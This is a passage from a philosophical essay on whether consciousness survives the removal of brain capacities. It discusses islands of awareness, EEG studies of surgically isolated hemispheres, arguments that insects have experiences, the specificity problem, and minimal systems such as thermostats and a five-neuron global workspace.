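*Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) asks whether brain tissue could be conscious if it had no input from the senses or the body and no way to produce movement. The paper calls such a case an *island of awareness*. Its candidates are a brain kept alive outside the skull, a surgically disconnected hemisphere, and a cerebral organoid, which is a small brain-like structure grown from stem cells.

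The neurophysiologist Marcello Massimini thinks that islands must exist. He gave his reasons to Farrow (2020), in *Finding islands in the uncharted waters of consciousness*, an interview for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People can be blind, deaf, fully paralysed or without bodily sensation and still be conscious.
2. So a person with an extreme combination of these losses, who can only blink one eye faintly, can be conscious.
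3. Cutting the last nerve fibre to that eyelid takes away nothing but the blink.
4. Losing a blink does not end anyone's experience.
5. So a brain that is completely cut off from the world can be conscious.

Steps 3 and 4 are strong. We know what the nerve fibre does, which is to carry a signal out of the brain to a muscle, and it would be bizarre if someone's inner life depended on it. The weak point is the move from step 1 to step 2. If step 1 means that different people have each of these losses, then step 2 is the inference from each to all. Massimini says that nobody would deny that the blinking patient is conscious, and that is surely right if she blinks out a message. But he has imagined this patient, and imagining her doesn't show that a real person could be in her position. (If she could not see, hear or feel anything, nobody could ask her a question either, so she would have to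 start the conversation.)

Step 2 has some evidence of its own. Bayne and colleagues cite a report of a conscious patient who had lost sight, hearing, touch and all movement from a combination of conditions. They also discuss the most severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain. These patients can at first communicate with the movements they have left, and many describe vivid dreams and hallucinations. They then lose all movement and much of their sensation, and can look brain-dead. Brain scans show no damage, and the limited EEG evidence shows normal waking activity or mild slowing. Patients who recover tend to be confused and to remember little, but some recall having been vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

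This is much better evidence than a list of people who were each blind, deaf or paralysed, because the same patients had several losses at once and some could describe the experience later. But their sensory loss was severe, not total, and their brains were otherwise intact, with language, memories and the capacity for self-awareness. Their cases suggest that consciousness can survive the loss of nearly all contact with the world, but provide little evidence about a system that lacks those mental capacities too.

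Massimini adds that islands would challenge functionalist views, on which consciousness depends on what a system does with its inputs to produce behaviour. This is true of versions that require current input and output, but many functionalists would count internal processing as enough, and a paralysed patient's brain can go on storing, comparing and broadcasting information. Tim Bayne says in the same interview that the global workspace theory could accommodate islands. Islands would be a bigger problem for theories on which the body or the surroundings are part of what makes up an experience.

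Arguments that proceed by small steps also need a reason for each step. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* describes a thought experiment in which researchers record the firing of every neuron in a woman's brain while she sees a green light, then play the same firing back into the same neurons. Next they disconnect the neurons from one another. The firing stays the same because the playback already controls it. If she still sees green, a scattered brain can be conscious. The article's challenge is to explain why anyone who accepted the playback should reject the later steps. A reader who can't believe that a scattered brain is conscious could reply that the connections mattered from the beginning, and that the playback had already made them useless. In Massimini's argument, by contrast, we have an independent reason to think that the nerve to the eyelid doesn't matter.

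### A hemisphere on its own

Surgeons may already have created islands of awareness unintentionally. To treat severe, drug-resistant epilepsy that starts in one hemisphere, they sometimes perform a *hemispherotomy*. They cut that hemisphere's connections to the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient is plainly conscious afterwards and can say so, but only the connected hemisphere can produce the words. If the isolated hemisphere had experiences, the patient would not know about them.

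Colombo and colleagues, who included Bayne, Seth and Massimini, examined EEG recordings from ten children before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The children were awake during the recordings, lying on a bed or in a parent's arms, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. Nineteen scalp electrodes recorded both sides of the brain, at most a year before surgery and again between seven months and almost three years after it. The researchers discarded every stretch that contained epileptic discharges, which left an average of about seven minutes per recording.

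After surgery, large slow waves of less than two cycles per second appeared over the isolated cortex. The team also measured how steeply EEG power falls as frequency rises. Power P at frequency f roughly follows P ∝ f^β, where β, the *spectral exponent*, is negative. Doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter if β is −2 and to an eighth if β is −3, so a more negative exponent means that slow activity dominates. In earlier studies, the exponent distinguished people who were awake or dreaming from people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

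The exponent in the isolated cortex became more negative in all ten children. The team compared it with recordings from 44 healthy children who were awake or napping, and found that its average fell between the averages for the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. Activity in the other hemisphere still resembled wakefulness. Each child's isolated cortex was therefore producing a pattern much like deep sleep while the child was awake.

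Cui, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery*, followed 16 other children for two years. The isolated side always showed either slow waves or very weak activity. Three to four months after surgery, nine also had bursts of activity separated by near-silence. Doctors see a similar pattern in very deep anaesthesia and coma, although the children's bursts contained epileptic spikes.

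### Why this suggests little or no consciousness

Colombo and colleagues cite a survey in which people woken from the deepest stage of sleep reported no experience about 70% of the time. Slow waves could plausibly cause this loss of consciousness. During a slow wave, many cortical neurons briefly fall silent together, which interrupts the long, complex exchanges between regions that several theories treat as necessary for consciousness. Sleepers are also more likely to report no dream when they have slow waves without much fast activity, the same pattern the isolated cortex produced.

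Colombo and colleagues cautiously conclude that the isolated cortex has reduced awareness or none. This is the most reasonable reading of the EEG, but there are several reasons not to treat it as settled.

Thirty percent of people woken from the deepest sleep report having experienced something. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers made volunteers unresponsive with anaesthetics or let them fall into non-REM sleep, then woke them and immediately asked what they had experienced. Most had experienced something. Massimini himself says in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that slow waves are "not watertight" as a sign of unconsciousness. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, can be awake and conscious while their brains produce strong slow waves.

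The isolated cortex was not simply asleep either. It lacked *spindles*, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus produces during normal sleep, and its slow waves were weaker and longer than a sleeper's. We know roughly how often sleepers dream because we can wake them and ask, which we can't do with this hemisphere. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small region with wake-like activity.

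The tissue was also unhealthy before it was disconnected. Twelve of the 16 children Cui and colleagues followed already had slow activity on the affected side before surgery, though that team counted waves of up to 7.5 cycles per second as slow. This is less of a problem for Colombo's study, which compared each child's cortex with its earlier state and found a clear change.

The evidence from brain scans is more mixed. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, used functional MRI to study 26 people after hemispherotomy, eight of whom had an isolated hemisphere intact enough to analyse. In those eight, the hemisphere's *default-mode network*, a set of regions that becomes more active when people daydream or remember, still worked together much as in healthy people. Normally, other regions become less active as this network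 becomes more active, and vice versa, but this opposition had weakened. Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Since it can also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, finding it adds only a little to the case for an island.

Blauwblomme and colleagues had earlier found organised networks in the isolated hemispheres of two boys. They used a computer program trained to tell minimally conscious patients from unresponsive ones, and it rated the isolated hemispheres as less like those of minimally conscious patients than the connected hemispheres were. The program had only those two categories, so it could at best classify even the connected hemisphere of the boy who spoke three languages as minimally conscious, which is a good reason not to take its rating of his isolated hemisphere too literally.

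All these measures have the same problem as the tests for consciousness that don't rely on report. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen (2020) point out in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, a reply to the original proposal, that researchers set the threshold for the perturbational complexity index from people's reports and behaviour. An island has neither, so nobody can check whether the threshold still applies. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless recommend trying the index on isolated hemispheres. This would be worth doing if it were safe, but the magnetic pulse could be risky in a brain prone to epilepsy.

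### Unclean removals

Even if we knew that the isolated cortex was unconscious, we could not conclude that consciousness requires senses and movement. When the surgeons cut the cortex's connections to the senses and muscles, they also cut off the signals from the brainstem and thalamus that keep the cortex awake.

Colombo and colleagues think that this second loss is the main cause of the slow waves. The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to its partner, yet it did not slow down significantly. Research on people in whom surgeons had cut only the links between the hemispheres supports them. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* reports that this operation is not enough to make one hemisphere sleep without the other. A comparison of the cases shows how the losses overlap:

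| Case | Senses and movement | Waking signals from below the cortex | Links to the other hemisphere | Evidence of consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting only the links between hemispheres | Kept | Kept | Cut | Patients are conscious |
| Most severe Guillain–Barré syndrome | Almost all lost | Kept | Kept | Some patients later recall experiences |
| Connected hemisphere after hemispherotomy | Kept | Kept | Cut | Patients are conscious |
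| Isolated hemisphere after hemispherotomy | Lost | Cut | Cut | No report possible; EEG resembles deep sleep |

The isolated hemisphere is the only case in the table that lost all three things, and it was also diseased, so the waking signals may not be what makes the difference, though they are the obvious guess. Perhaps a cortex can do without any one or two of the three, but not all of them.

These losses are hard to separate anatomically. Signals from every sense except smell reach the cortex through the thalamus, so a surgeon who cuts off the thalamus also cuts off sight, hearing and touch. A cleaner test would leave the cortex connected to the thalamus and brainstem and remove everything outside the brain. Bayne and colleagues describe an experiment that came fairly close. A team removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and restored some of the cells' functions for several hours.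 The team found no sign of coordinated activity across the brain, but they had used a solution that suppresses neural activity, so we can't infer from this result whether such a brain could be conscious.

A removal can also take away too little. In some patients, the isolated hemisphere may still receive signals from the nerves for smell. One child in Cui's study had seizures again a year after surgery, and scans showed that some fibres had survived. If anyone had found signs of consciousness in that child's supposedly isolated hemisphere, the surviving fibres would have been an obvious explanation.

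What we should infer from the sleep-like activity also depends on what the waking signals do. Bayne and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. The signals might merely cause the cortex to become conscious, as lightning can start a forest fire that a cigarette could also have started. In that case an artificial substitute, such as electrical or chemical stimulation, might wake an isolated hemisphere. Or activity below the cortex might be part of consciousness itself, as Merker believes, and then the cortex could not be conscious on its own, however much it was stimulated. Stimulating an isolated hemisphere could show whether its slow waves give way to a normal waking pattern. But a waking pattern would be compatible with both views, and the hemisphere would still have no way to report an experience.

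## Do findings about damaged human brains carry over to insects and other animals?

Clive Wearing learned to speak, play Bach and recognise his wife before he lost his memory. An animal that never had a memory for past events has no skills or knowledge acquired with one. Before applying his case to such an animal, we need to know whether his conscious life still depended on the memory he used to have.

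Memory, language or a cortex might be necessary for developing a conscious mind but not for keeping one. Similarly, masons need a wooden frame to hold up a stone arch until the last stone is in place. The arch then stands without the frame, but this doesn't show that they could have built it without one.

### Lost or never had

One way to find out would be to compare adults who had lost a capacity with otherwise similar people who were born without it. If only the adults were conscious, the capacity's past contribution would matter. If both groups were conscious, humans would not need the capacity to develop consciousness or to keep it. Children who grow up deaf and without signs are strong evidence that people don't need language for either. If newborns are conscious, they are evidence that people don't need a remembered past either.

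But people born without something may also have compensated for its absence. David Rosenthal gives an example from monkeys in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*. If the primary visual cortex is damaged in the first year of life, the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, takes over its work, and the resulting vision might well be conscious. Rosenthal argues that in older monkeys, vision after the same injury is not conscious. So if a monkey manages well after an early injury, we learn little about what the rest of its brain could have done without rewiring.

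Both late and early losses can therefore make a capacity look more dispensable than it is. After a late loss, something the capacity helped to build may remain, and after an early loss, another part of the brain may take over. A late loss can also make a capacity look *less* dispensable than it is, because a sudden injury may disturb healthy tissue, as in the Sprague effect. None of these problems applies to a healthy bee, because it never had a cortex.

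Even people born without a capacity, such as newborns who can't yet speak, have brains that evolved in a species that has long had it. To apply findings about human brains to another species, we need to compare what the two species' brains do.

### From the midbrain to the bee

Barron, a biologist, and Klein, a philosopher, have made the most detailed attempt at such a comparison. Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, argue that insects have experiences. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, restate the argument and fill in some of the details. It goes roughly like this:

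1. In humans and other vertebrates, the midbrain and the structures around it are enough for basic experience.
2. They are enough because they build a model of the moving animal in its surroundings, adjusted to what the animal needs.
3. The insect brain builds an equivalent model.
4. So insects probably have experiences too.

This is the remainder version of the argument from capacity removal, with its missing premise filled in. Line 2 is a theory of which similarities matter. Without such a theory, comparing a bee with a person would be no better than comparing turkeys with cattle.

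Line 1 comes mainly from Merker. Klein and Barron add that consciousness does not reliably depend on any part of the cortex, citing the study of R among others. Inferring from such cases that people can be conscious without any cortex would repeat the mistake of assuming that if each part is dispensable, all the parts together are. The finding that many general anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex supports their view better, though we would expect that even if the subcortex only kept the cortex running.

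The theory in line 2 is also Merker's. Besides helping an animal decide what to do, the model helps it separate sensory changes caused by its own movement from changes in the world. When you turn your head, for example, the image of the room sweeps across your eyes, but the room doesn't seem to move. Making this separation once, in a model that all the senses share, is more efficient than making it for each sense separately. It is also more accurate, because each sense carries different information about how the body is moving.

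For line 3, Klein and Barron match the parts of the insect brain to the parts of the vertebrate brain by the jobs they do:

| Job | In vertebrates | In insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal among the things around it | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Tracking needs such as hunger and sleep | Hypothalamus and nearby cell groups | Small clusters of neurons that adjust the activity of others |
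| Learning what matters from experience | Several sites in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Settling which of several possible actions wins | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum |

The *central complex*, in the middle of the insect brain, receives information about moving objects, the polarisation of light from the sky and the position of the insect's body. It adjusts visual information to account for the insect's own movement and allows the insect to hold a course. The *mushroom bodies* are a pair of structures whose connections change as the insect learns. The *protocerebrum* is a large region that joins the other two and passes the result towards the muscles.

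A honey bee's brain has fewer than a million neurons, compared with 68 million in a mouse's and 86 billion in a human's. The nucleus accumbens, one part of the human reward system, is bigger than a bee's whole brain, yet a bee does a similar job with only a few neurons. Klein and Barron think that only the brain's organisation matters for consciousness, and that insects have enough neurons for it.

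Merker had excluded insects in 2007, relying on a 1989 description in which the head gathers information but clusters of neurons further down the body choose the movements. Klein and Barron call this outdated, because a small injury near the central complex can leave an insect unable to start actions on its own. They later counted Merker among the commentators who broadly agreed with them.

Their test also excludes some animals. The nematode worm *C. elegans* can learn and combines several kinds of information in a central nervous system, but it has no senses that tell it where things are. When hungry, it moves around more, in random directions, whereas a hungry bee flies back to where it found food before. Klein and Barron conclude that the worm has no experiences. "Equivalent" therefore has a definite meaning in their argument, and biologists can check whether an animal qualifies.

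### Is the midbrain enough?

Most critics disputed the first two lines. Key, Arlinghaus and Browman (2016), in *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience*, question whether the midbrain is sufficient for experience and whether it combines the senses into a representation that drives behaviour. Key (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?*, writes that no scientifically plausible theory locates experience in the midbrain. That is true only if we have already decided that Merker's theory is implausible.

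Like Allen-Hermanson, the philosopher Christopher Hill (2016) objects in *Insects* that most of Merker's evidence shows at best that the midbrain is necessary for consciousness, whereas line 1 needs it to be sufficient. The evidence that it is sufficient comes from children with little or no cortex. Hill finds their behaviour too primitive to be convincing, since people with blindsight can also turn towards objects and track them. He suggests that the children's smiles and cries, like those of infants, could express unconscious needs and serve to get help from their parents. A considerable drawback of this explanation is that anyone who accepts it has to take seriously that a crying newborn may feel nothing.

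Hill also doubts that the midbrain does all the relevant combining of sensory information. When we listen to someone speak, we combine the sound with the movement of their lips, and he thinks it plausible that our awareness of the two together depends on the cortex. In one experiment, magnetic pulses to the back of the parietal cortex interfered with combining sight and touch. So even if experience requires a unified model, the model behind human experience might be partly or wholly in the cortex.

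In *Insect consciousness*, a reply to 19 commentaries, Klein and Barron (2016) distinguish the *capacity* for experience from its *contents*. They agree that the cortex strongly influences what people experience. A person with blindsight has lost visual contents but can still have experiences. Their claim about the midbrain concerns only the capacity to have any experience at all, and they allow that other parts of the brain may affect whether that capacity is ever used.

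This answers Hill, but it weakens the argument about insects. Suppose the human midbrain provides a capacity for experience, but nobody feels anything without some cortex. A bee with an equivalent of the midbrain but not of the cortex might then have a capacity that it never uses. Klein and Barron reply that humans and insects process information in fundamentally the same way, so either both have the capacity or neither does. But this assumes that the shared processing is what matters for experience, which is what Hill was questioning.

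Klein and Barron have a better reply to Allen-Hermanson's point about cortical activity in people coming round from anaesthesia. They quote the study's passage in full, including its statement that "only minimal cortical activity" is necessary at that stage. There was very little activity outside the anterior cingulate cortex. People with damage to both sides of that region may stop moving and speaking almost entirely, but Klein and Barron cite substantial evidence that they remain conscious. Together with R's case, this makes the anterior cingulate an unlikely seat of consciousness, though it doesn't show that a person could be conscious without any cortex.

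### Robots and cockroach legs

Shelley Adamo, who studies insect behaviour, objects that simple machinery can produce impressive behaviour without any experience. *Consciousness explained or consciousness redefined?* (Adamo, 2016) argues that if consciousness is just the kind of information processing that Barron and Klein describe, then some self-navigating robots are conscious too. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* notes that critics of insect consciousness often accept that bees do clever things, but say that we could build a robot to do them and would not think it conscious.

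Klein and Barron (2016), in *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse*, answer that they never *defined* experience as integrated processing. That is fair, but the problem remains. If a model of oneself in one's surroundings is sufficient for experience, however experience is defined, then a robot that maps a room, corrects for its own movement and returns to its charger when the battery is low seems to qualify. Klein and Barron say that no existing artefact qualifies, as far as they know. They also want any proposed function to be closely tied to problems that living things had to solve as they evolved. They need either to explain why being alive is a requirement or to accept that a suitable robot would be conscious. If they accept this, Adamo's example counts against them only for people who are sure that such a robot wouldn't be conscious.

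Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, gives the example of a single cockroach leg attached to a cluster of about 1,000 neurons, which can show something like *learned helplessness*. Animals show learned helplessness when they are slow to learn to avoid electric shocks after earlier shocks they could not escape, and researchers have used it in dogs as a model of depression. Adamo writes that either the leg can be depressed or this behaviour can occur without any psychological experience.

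The leg is a good reason not to infer depression from slow learning. But it is a weak objection to Klein and Barron, who agree that behaviour alone can never show which animals are conscious. On their theory, the leg feels nothing because it has no model of an animal moving through its surroundings.

Adamo's account of the wiring is a more serious objection because it puts line 3 in doubt. Information about harmful stimuli reaches both the mushroom bodies and the central complex, but there are no direct connections between the mushroom bodies and the part of the central complex that produces escape. Few neurons carry signals out of either structure. A honey bee's mushroom bodies may contain 170,000 neurons whose connections stay inside them, but only a few hundred that send signals elsewhere. Ants finding their way home may switch between remembered landmarks and cues from the sky. If an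 ant's brain handles these separately, it may not have the unified model that Klein and Barron describe.

In their account, the protocerebrum connects the two structures. Adamo accepts that its upper part is poorly understood and strongly connected to both. She also notes that some neurons leaving the mushroom bodies end in the area where neurons leading to the central complex begin. The dispute about line 3 is therefore partly about how these regions are connected, and a better map of the insect brain could change it.

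Adamo compares this wiring with a network in the human cortex that combines sensation, emotion and memory. In patients with electrodes inside their brains, a painful laser pulse activated the insula and the amygdala more than 120 milliseconds before the patients' earliest movement to signal pain. Adamo infers that detecting harm is not yet pain, and that the experience arises only when a wider network also becomes active. She allows that other animals might use different structures for this, but thinks insects lack anything comparable. However, the patient's case that Feinstein and colleagues described suggests that even in humans, pain may not require all the activity that accompanies it.

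Adamo also asked what a robot would gain from feeling pain. Klein and Barron answer that pain lets an animal weigh an injury against its other needs, as crabs and their relatives seem to do. This explains why an animal benefits from an injury signal that it can weigh against hunger, but not why the signal should hurt, since a robot could make the same trade-off by comparing two numbers.

### Functions that move

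*Integrating mammalian and non-mammalian consciousness research* (2026) describes a conflict between two lines of research. Researchers who study humans and other mammals often treat the cortex as crucial, perhaps even necessary, for consciousness, but there is growing behavioural evidence that fish and invertebrates, which have no cortex, are conscious.

Mallatt and Feinberg propose that conscious perception moved from the roof of the midbrain to the cortex as mammals evolved. If they are right, the conflict disappears for fish, because every human could need a cortex to be conscious even if fish do not. Evidence that humans need one would then not apply to fish.

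The reverse inference is no safer. People might be able to do without the roof of the midbrain while a trout could not, because a part of the human brain that trout lack may have taken over its role.

The animal experiments fit this picture fairly well. Rats manage much better without a cortex than monkeys do, as we would expect if more of the brain's work had moved to the cortex in primates. But most of these experiments concern behaviour. Walking and feeding could have come to depend on the cortex while basic experience did not, or the other way round.

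Klein and Barron find the proposal intriguing and say they could accept it. They cautiously agree with Merker that humans can be conscious without a cortex, but they don't think their argument requires this. They also stress that an animal with a damaged cortex is not the same as one that never had a cortex. Both points leave room for insects and fish to be conscious even if humans need a cortex. But the same reasoning also weakens human evidence in favor of consciousness in these animals, and an important part of Klein and Barron's evidence that the midbrain matters comes from the effects of injuries, drugs and surgery on human brains. If human brains may have changed so much that our needing a cortex would be no evidence about fish, then our not needing one would be weak evidence about them too.

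The proposal helps even less with insects. Biologists don't know whether the central complex and the vertebrate midbrain system evolved from a common ancestral structure or separately. If they evolved separately, no function moved from one to the other, and the case for insects must depend entirely on how similar the two systems' functions are.

Some of the strongest opponents of the view that insects are conscious agree that this is the right comparison. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* argues that humans need a cortex to have experiences, but not that every animal does. It uses the cortex as a guide to the kind of computation an animal would need, and concludes that there is only weak evidence of that computation in insects.

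### How close does the match have to be?

No animal's brain does exactly what ours does, so a theory based on people needs to specify how much of the human process an animal must share to be conscious. The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls this the *specificity problem* in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021). It affects nearly every theory that explains human consciousness in terms of mental processes. The blogger SelfAwarePatterns, discussing the paper in *The specificity problem* (2022), asks what a global workspace must include. Broadcasting information to some other systems might be enough, or those systems might have to include memory for past events, planning or self-awareness.

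Higher-order theories have the same difficulty, as bees illustrate. If an animal only needs to represent which changes in its senses it caused itself, a bee probably qualifies, since its brain corrects for the bee's own movement. If the animal has to represent how certain it is, the answer is less clear. Barron and a colleague trained bees to choose between two visual patterns for a reward, with bitter quinine for a wrong choice, and let them leave without choosing. The bees did better overall when they could leave, especially when the task was hard. This looks like a response to uncertainty, but Klein and Barron point out that a bee might simply leave whenever neither pattern attracts it more than the other. If the theory requires an explicit thought such as "I am seeing blue", bees almost certainly don't qualify.

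Klein and Barron's exchange with Key stalled on this problem. Key proposes that a conscious brain must contain networks that monitor and represent its own sensory processing. Klein and Barron reply that insects already meet this requirement if statistical summaries of sensory input, or networks with feedback, are enough. They suspect Key would require more, but he would then have to say how much more without assuming a second brain that watches the first.

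SelfAwarePatterns describes four ways of dealing with the problem that Shevlin considers:

- **Conservatism** requires most or all of the human process, so only humans and perhaps a few other species are conscious.
- **Liberalism** accepts anything that fits the theory in its most general form. A network of computers that share the time with one another would then have a very simple global workspace.
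- **Incrementalism** makes consciousness a matter of degree.
- **Rejectionism** denies that there is any fact about whether an animal is conscious.

Carruthers moved to rejectionism after giving up his higher-order theory. The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument* gives a reason to resist incrementalism, which looks like the obvious compromise. A person who is half awake, or who can barely make out a shape in the mist, has a dim experience, but there is still definitely something it is like to have it. If consciousness is either present or absent while similarity to humans comes in degrees, the theory may give no answer for some animals. *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* argues that future research is unlikely to persuade us that there are no facts about consciousness to discover beyond healthy adult humans. That seems right, since a newborn either is in pain or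 isn't, even if a theory can't settle which.

The argument from capacity removal can help a little here. Wearing's case shows that a workspace can support consciousness without drawing on memories of last week, and Brother John's shows that it can do so without passing anything on to speech. Such cases rule out the strictest conservatism, because some conscious humans don't meet its requirements. But each case removes only one human capacity, while a bee lacks many at once.

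Shevlin's own solution has two stages. Researchers first look for abilities that reliably go with consciousness in people, such as certain forms of learning, without relying on any one theory. If an animal has these abilities, they then examine whether its nervous system works in the way that theories of consciousness predict. His example is the lancelet, a small, simple, fish-like creature that few people think is conscious. If a lancelet passed the behavioural tests, researchers would look more closely at its nervous system before concluding that it was conscious. SelfAwarePatterns objects that this seems to rule out consciousness in any system built differently from us. The second stage does carry that risk, but the risk is smaller if the theories describe what a brain does rather than which parts it has.

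### Start with animals or with people?

According to Rosenthal, the philosopher Kristin Andrews thinks researchers should instead assume by default that animals in general are conscious, and then study how consciousness differs between species. In Closer To Truth's *Andrews's Consciousness Without Complex Brains*, she compares scientists who study only humans to biologists who know of life on only one planet. Neither group can tell which features are essential and which just happen to be present. Adding monkeys and rats helps less than it seems to, because all mammals probably inherited consciousness from the same ancestor. Bees and octopuses might have evolved it independently, in which case anything they lack would not be necessary for consciousness.

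This is the argument from capacity removal with species in place of patients, and the comparison shows its weak point. Taylor could tell people afterwards that she had been in pain, but a bee can't, so the argument relies on the default assumption instead of a report. Bees have no cortex, so if they are conscious then consciousness doesn't require one, but whether they are conscious is what we wanted to know. Andrews's assumption is a good reason to study bees, as long as nobody then cites it as evidence about them.

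In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) review evidence on emotion, attention, prediction, sleep and the distinction between self and other, but accept that there can still be no formal certainty about whether insects are conscious. *Phenomenal interface theory* adds that even if such evidence convinced us that they are, we would still want to know how and why.

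Rosenthal thinks that behaviour can show that an animal has a mental state but not whether the state is conscious, because people perceive, want and decide things unconsciously. He defends the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule that we should develop a theory that works for humans and then see which parts of it apply to which animals, since we understand what "conscious" refers to only from our own case. If no current theory is good enough, Rosenthal says, we need a better one, just as physicists needed a better theory of motion.

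Dennett is right that we have to begin with people, and in practice everyone does. Researchers look for certain behaviours in bees because those behaviours go with consciousness in humans. But beginning with people doesn't tell us which theory to apply. Dennett's own theory led him to think that animals are probably never in conscious states, whereas Rosenthal's higher-order theory leads him to expect that some are. A theory developed from people who can report their experiences may also include features that are needed only for reporting.

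Rosenthal's main example shows how hard it is to follow the rule without assuming too much. In the 1960s surgeons removed the primary visual cortex of a monkey named Helen. After adjusting, she could walk around obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in mid-air. People with this damage lose conscious sight in the affected part of their visual field, so Rosenthal considers it beyond serious question that Helen did this without consciously seeing anything. If so, skilful and sustained behaviour does not prove conscious sight.

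But reaching that conclusion means applying a finding about damaged human brains to a monkey, and so assuming that conscious sight depends on the same piece of cortex in both species. There is some reason to doubt this. TN, the only known person with a comparable loss, can avoid obstacles but never became as fluent at it as Helen did. Rosenthal suggests this is because TN, who was 52 when his brain was injured, was too used to relying on conscious sight. But Helen may also have still seen consciously after her operation. Rosenthal warns against taking for granted that her sight was conscious before it, though he thinks experiments make this almost certain. He should be equally careful about assuming that it was unconscious afterwards.

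## How simple a system could the argument reach?

Once we judge whether a bee is conscious by what its brain does, there is no obvious reason to stop the removals at bees. We could take away the bee's memory for flowers, then its sense of smell, then most of its neurons, and ask each time whether that loss alone would end its experience. If the answer is always no, the argument eventually implies that something as simple as a thermostat is conscious.

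David Chalmers deliberately applied this reasoning to a simpler system in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*. Lloyd, a philosopher, had used a small artificial neural network as a model of consciousness, and Chalmers asked why the model couldn't be even simpler. A thermostat also turns an input into an output, and it represents one fact about the world, whether it is hot or cold.

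Chalmers then went through the obvious requirements for consciousness. Requiring the ability to report experiences is too strict, since dogs and cats seem to have experiences they can't report. Requiring introspection also seems too strict, since a dog might see things without being able to think about its own seeing. He called language, rich concepts and the like "frills". That leaves the ability to tell things apart and use the difference to control behaviour, which a thermostat has. He also imagined a traumatised creature that had lost every sensory distinction except hot and cold, and suggested that it would still have experiences.

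Of these removals, only the removal of language has strong evidence from humans. It is easy to believe that the traumatised creature is conscious because we picture a person or an animal that has lost nearly all its senses but kept its other mental capacities. A thermostat lacks those capacities too, and even if consciousness can survive the loss of any one capacity, it may not survive the loss of all of them together. Chalmers concluded only that it seems "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

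### Trivial realisations

People who are sure that a thermostat feels nothing can use such simple systems against theories of consciousness. Henry Shevlin, who also described the specificity problem, does this in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*. His argument goes like this:

1. According to some theory, any system with mechanism M is conscious.
2. Someone could build a very simple system that has M.
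3. That system would not be conscious.
4. So M is not sufficient for consciousness, and the theory is false.

Shevlin aims this at theories that identify consciousness with a kind of information processing, including workspace and higher-order theories. For most of them, he asks only what would follow if line 2 were true and doesn't try to prove it. The exception is integrated information theory. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large network of simple logic gates, each only checking whether its inputs differ, can score as high as you like on that theory's measure of consciousness.

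Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) had already made a similar argument in *Consciousness & the small network argument* by counting neurons. If consciousness requires feedback, two neurons that excite each other provide it. Three connected neurons can fire in synchrony. Seven are enough for a network in which signals compete and the winner settles into a stable state, which some models connect with consciousness. If consciousness requires a loop of perception and action, a thermostat has one, and two neurons can represent it.

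Their most elaborate example is less convincing. Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman had proposed that consciousness requires a cluster of neurons that is only loosely connected to the rest of the network and can be in many different states. Herzog and colleagues arrange nine neurons in three groups of three, and describe each neuron's state by p bits, which allows 2^p states. The neurons in a group agree on their state by majority vote, taking 100 milliseconds over the first bit and half as long over each bit as over the one before. Since 100 + 50 + 25 + … never reaches 200, they can agree on any number of bits within 200 milliseconds. But this works only because each "neuron" can store unlimited information and vote faster and faster, which makes the neurons themselves complex.

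### A workspace made of five neurons

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) reduces global workspace theory to four conditions. First, a conscious system has modules that work in parallel. Second, the modules' contents compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace, and which contents enter depends on both the strength of the signals and the current state of the workspace. Third, the workspace keeps these contents and works on them, partly to make them coherent. Fourth, it broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules.

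They arrived at this short list partly by imagining removals and other changes. If a person's working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, she would hardly become unconscious, so the workspace doesn't have to be small. If she gained a module that sent information to the workspace but received none back, she would presumably stay conscious too, so the broadcast doesn't have to reach every module. This applies the argument from capacity removal to the parts of a theory, using imagined patients instead of real ones.

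As an objection to their own view, they describe five neurons that come close to meeting all four conditions. With some invented details, the network could work as follows:

1. Two sensory neurons, the modules, measure the brightness of the light on the left and on the right.
2. An ignition neuron compares the two readings and lets one side through only if its reading is higher by more than 1.
3. A processing neuron stores that side until the other side replaces it. Together with the ignition neuron, it forms the workspace.
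4. An action neuron receives the stored side and swings a robot arm towards it.
5. The processing neuron also signals back to the sensory neurons, which adds 1 to the reading on the stored side.

Suppose that the light on the left stays the same while the light on the right grows brighter:

| Light on the left | Light on the right | Readings, including any boost | Side in the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
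| 3 | 1 | 3 and 1 | Left |
| 3 | 5 | 4 and 5 | Left |
| 3 | 7 | 4 and 7 | Right |

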